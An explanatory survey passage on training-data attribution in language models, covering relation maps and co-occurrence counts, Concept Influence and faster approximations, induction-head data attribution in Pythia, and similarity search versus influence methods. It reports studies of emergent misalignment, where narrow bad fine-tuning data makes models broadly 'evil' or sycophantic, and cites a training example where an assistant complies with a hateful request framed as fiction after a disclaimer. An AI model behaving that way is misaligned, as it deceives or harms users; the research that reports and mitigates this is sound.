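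They tested a map by editing the subject's vector with it and checking whether the model gave a different answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. They then compared the success rate with how often the subjects and objects appeared together in the training text. The correlation was 0.82 for OLMo 7B, whose training data is public. Counts of the subjects or objects alone correlated less strongly, at about 0.6 to 0.7. The success rate was consistently above 90% once the average subject-object pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo 1B.

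OLMo's developers also released copies of the model from different stages of training. Relations whose pairs had passed the threshold after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the training text, tended to have good maps by then, so the link does not depend only on how long the model has trained. A model can also state facts correctly without a good linear map. OLMo 7B named the constellation of a star correctly 84% of the time, but edits worked only 44% of the time. Each star and its constellation occurred together only 21 times on average.

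The 24 relations also differ in ways other than frequency. In the static word vectors of Korchinski and colleagues, analogies still held after every co-occurrence of the paired words was deleted. Frequent pairs may likewise have good maps because their words are common and appear in many informative contexts. Distinguishing this from an effect of co-occurrence would require removing the passages that mention both words and retraining the model.

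Merullo and colleagues also predicted word counts from the quality of the maps. A predictor trained on OLMo estimated an object's count in GPT-J's training text to within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% when it used only the model's confidence and accuracy. The estimates can depend heavily on the example. "Princess Diana" actually occurred 27,094 times, but the prediction was 5,826 based on Prince William and 131 based on Prince Harry. The method is useful for guessing roughly what an undisclosed corpus contains, but it can't identify a passage.

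### From a direction to fine-tuning examples

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) applies influence functions to a direction to find individual training examples. Ordinary influence functions estimate which training examples made a particular output more likely. The examples they identify often share words with that output, even when they have little to do with the behaviour of interest. *Concept Influence* instead uses the general formula that Silva and colleagues applied to bias scores, with the score set to *B* = *v*·*a*(*x*), where *v* is a direction for a trait such as "evil" and *a*(*x*) is the model's vector for a test text *x* at one layer. The direction stays fixed, so the result shows which training examples move *a*(*x*) along it, but not where the direction came from.

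Since this is slow, they also derive faster approximations. Replacing *H* and the other tables of derivatives with identity matrices leaves only the training loss's pull on the example's own vector along *v*. Projection Difference approximates this pull. It projects the training response onto *v* and subtracts the projection of the response the model would have written itself. Vector Filter uses only the projection of the training response.

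Suppose one training response has a projection of 5, and so does the model's own response to the same prompt. A second training response has a projection of 3, and the model's own response to that prompt has −1. Vector Filter ranks the first training response higher, although the model would learn little new from it. Projection Difference scores the two training responses 0 and 4. The time savings are large, but the times below exclude the work of estimating *H*.

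| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 seconds |

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on bad examples of one narrow kind makes it behave badly in general. They used four datasets: extreme opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice and wrong solutions to maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom of the ranking, fine-tuned the model again and had another language model rate how evil its answers were from 0 to 100.

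On all four datasets, removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced evil in Qwen2.5-7B more reliably than the other methods did. Training on only the top 10 to 20% could produce a more evil model than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, the evil score was about 1 with the full dataset and roughly ten times higher with the top-ranked examples. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the maths problems, whose text looks nothing like the evil answers that a model gives after training on them.

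Methods that need less compute did better in other tests. Projection Difference was best at reducing sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) on the opinions and medical datasets. On real conversations from the OpenAssistant project, fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the full dataset raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on only the 5% ranked safest by Vector Filter, the method that needs the least compute, gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same instruction-following score of 67. All of these evil scores are low, so the safety gain is small in absolute terms.

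These results support using a direction to choose what to remove, because retraining tests that choice directly. They are weaker evidence that the scores measure influence. Rankings from the methods that use *v* resembled each other more than rankings from the methods that need less compute resembled those from ordinary influence functions. Kowal and colleagues conclude that the methods that need less compute measure how well an example aligns with the direction, not what would happen if it were removed. The experiments also cover only fine-tuning data. Finding the source of a direction in a general training corpus is much harder, because the relevant text makes up less than half of the data.

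One could apply the formula to a text embedder by setting *B* to the projection of a text's embedding onto a direction such as formality. With contrastive training, the loss term would also have to account for the batch.

### Removing and repeating pretraining text

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) studies the earlier stage, when a model learns from general text. It traces parts of the network, mainly induction heads, instead of directions. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared in a text, the head makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs". The method estimates how much each training sample influences a measure of the head's performance, using only the head's own parameters. This keeps *H* manageable but ignores effects that reach the head through other parts of the network.

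The experiments used four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, whose training data and order are public. During the period when induction heads normally form, the researchers either cancelled the updates from the most influential samples or inserted extra copies of those samples, changing at most 10% of the data. Cancelling the updates delayed or weakened the heads, while repeating the samples made them form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had almost no effect.

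Many of the most influential samples were highly repetitive text, such as XML files, database rows and meaningless strings. Chen and colleagues had a language model describe these patterns and write programs to generate more of them. Adding artificial text based on the 14-million-parameter model's influential samples raised the 160-million-parameter model's induction score from 0.508 to 0.558. Text based on the larger model's own influential samples raised the score only to 0.521.

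No small set of samples was essential, though. The heads in the altered and unaltered models eventually reached similar scores. The scores continued to rise even when Chen and colleagues cancelled the updates from a random 95% of the samples in the critical period. Influential samples seem to mainly affect how quickly a head forms. This resembles the deletion experiments with static word vectors.

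The models that formed induction heads sooner also became better at using earlier text to predict later text. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the heads cause this ability, but they acknowledge that other causes are possible. Repetitive training text could have separately helped the heads form and improved the ability.

It isn't clear how well the method works for directions. Chen and colleagues describe how to apply it to SAE features, but they give only a few examples and don't confirm them by retraining. They also traced heads in OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, where retraining would have taken too much compute.

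### Similar passages and influential ones

An approach that needs much less computation is to embed the training texts and look for those most similar to the model's output. Li and colleagues compared this approach with two influence methods, LoGRA and their own LoRIF. Both store a compressed gradient for every training example to avoid recomputing the gradients for each new question. LoRIF compresses them further by approximating each table of numbers in a gradient as the product of two lists, so a 100-by-100 table takes up 200 numbers instead of 10,000.

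The similarity method, RepSim, compares the last layer's vectors for the last token of each text. For 1,000 responses written by OLMo 3 7B, each method searched 2.2 million fine-tuning examples. A language model rated the top result's relevance from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues then trained OLMo for one step on the top eight results and measured how much more likely the original response became. On GPT-2 small, they also trained models on 100 random halves of the data and checked how well each method predicted the differences between the models.

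| Method | Relevance of top result (OLMo 3) | Effect of one training step (OLMo 3) | Correlation with retraining (GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepSim (similarity) | 2.83 | 0.14% | 0.01 |
| LoGRA (influence) | 2.49 | 0.55% | 0.31 |
| LoRIF (influence) | 3.04 | 0.99% | 0.34 |

RepSim's results looked more relevant than LoGRA's but had only about a quarter of the effect. The one-step test favours influence methods because they choose examples by their gradients, which the training step then follows. In the retraining test, which doesn't have this bias, RepSim's predictions were practically worthless.

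However, RepSim may not be the best version of similarity search. It does not correct for the few very large coordinates that dominate cosine similarity in many plain language models. A contrastively trained embedder would probably find more relevant passages, but it is unclear whether those passages would also be more influential.

Influential examples can also look unrelated to the question. Both influence methods often chose the same fine-tuning example for questions on sensitive subjects, including the psychological effects of verbal abuse and a case of legal negligence. In the example, a user asks for a hateful monologue under the pretence of documenting a fictional future, and the assistant adds a disclaimer and then complies. RepSim didn't retrieve it for these questions. Li and colleagues suggest that the model learned a general pattern of adding a disclaimer and then complying. They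 don't report removing the example and retraining, so this is a plausible guess.

### Similar passages presented as sources

Some systems nevertheless show users similar training passages as an explanation of an output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model that presents three explanations for each piece of text it writes: the influential words of the prompt, the concepts involved, and passages from the training data.

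The concept explanation comes from the model's own calculation. Steerling's last vector is a sum of concept directions and a remainder, so each concept's contribution to a word's score is exact. The training passages come from a separate search:

1. A small embedder computes a vector for each of about 11 billion training passages.
2. Steerling processes the piece of text it has written, and the program averages the token vectors.
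3. A small network converts this average into the other embedder's space.
4. An approximate search returns the passages with the highest cosine similarity.

These steps don't measure how a passage affected Steerling's parameters. Madsen and colleagues call the search a "scalable proxy for influence" and not a causal account. In a test with 1,000 training passages as queries, the search returned the query passage among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that compressing the index loses little, but it doesn't test the conversion from Steerling's vectors or whether the passages influenced the model.

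Such a display shows that the training data contains a certain passage, which a reader can compare with the output. If the two are nearly identical, the output may have been copied. The display also helps someone who wants to know whether a claim appeared in the training data. Even word matching can do as well as influence methods at finding passages that state a fact, according to research that Kowal and colleagues cite.

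The display doesn't establish that the output depended on the passage. Thousands of other passages may contain the same information, in which case removing this one would probably change nothing. Finding no similar passage isn't evidence that no training passage influenced the output, since an influential example, like the hateful monologue, may not resemble the output much. "Similar passages in the training data" would be an accurate label for such results, while "sources" suggests a causal link that nobody has tested.
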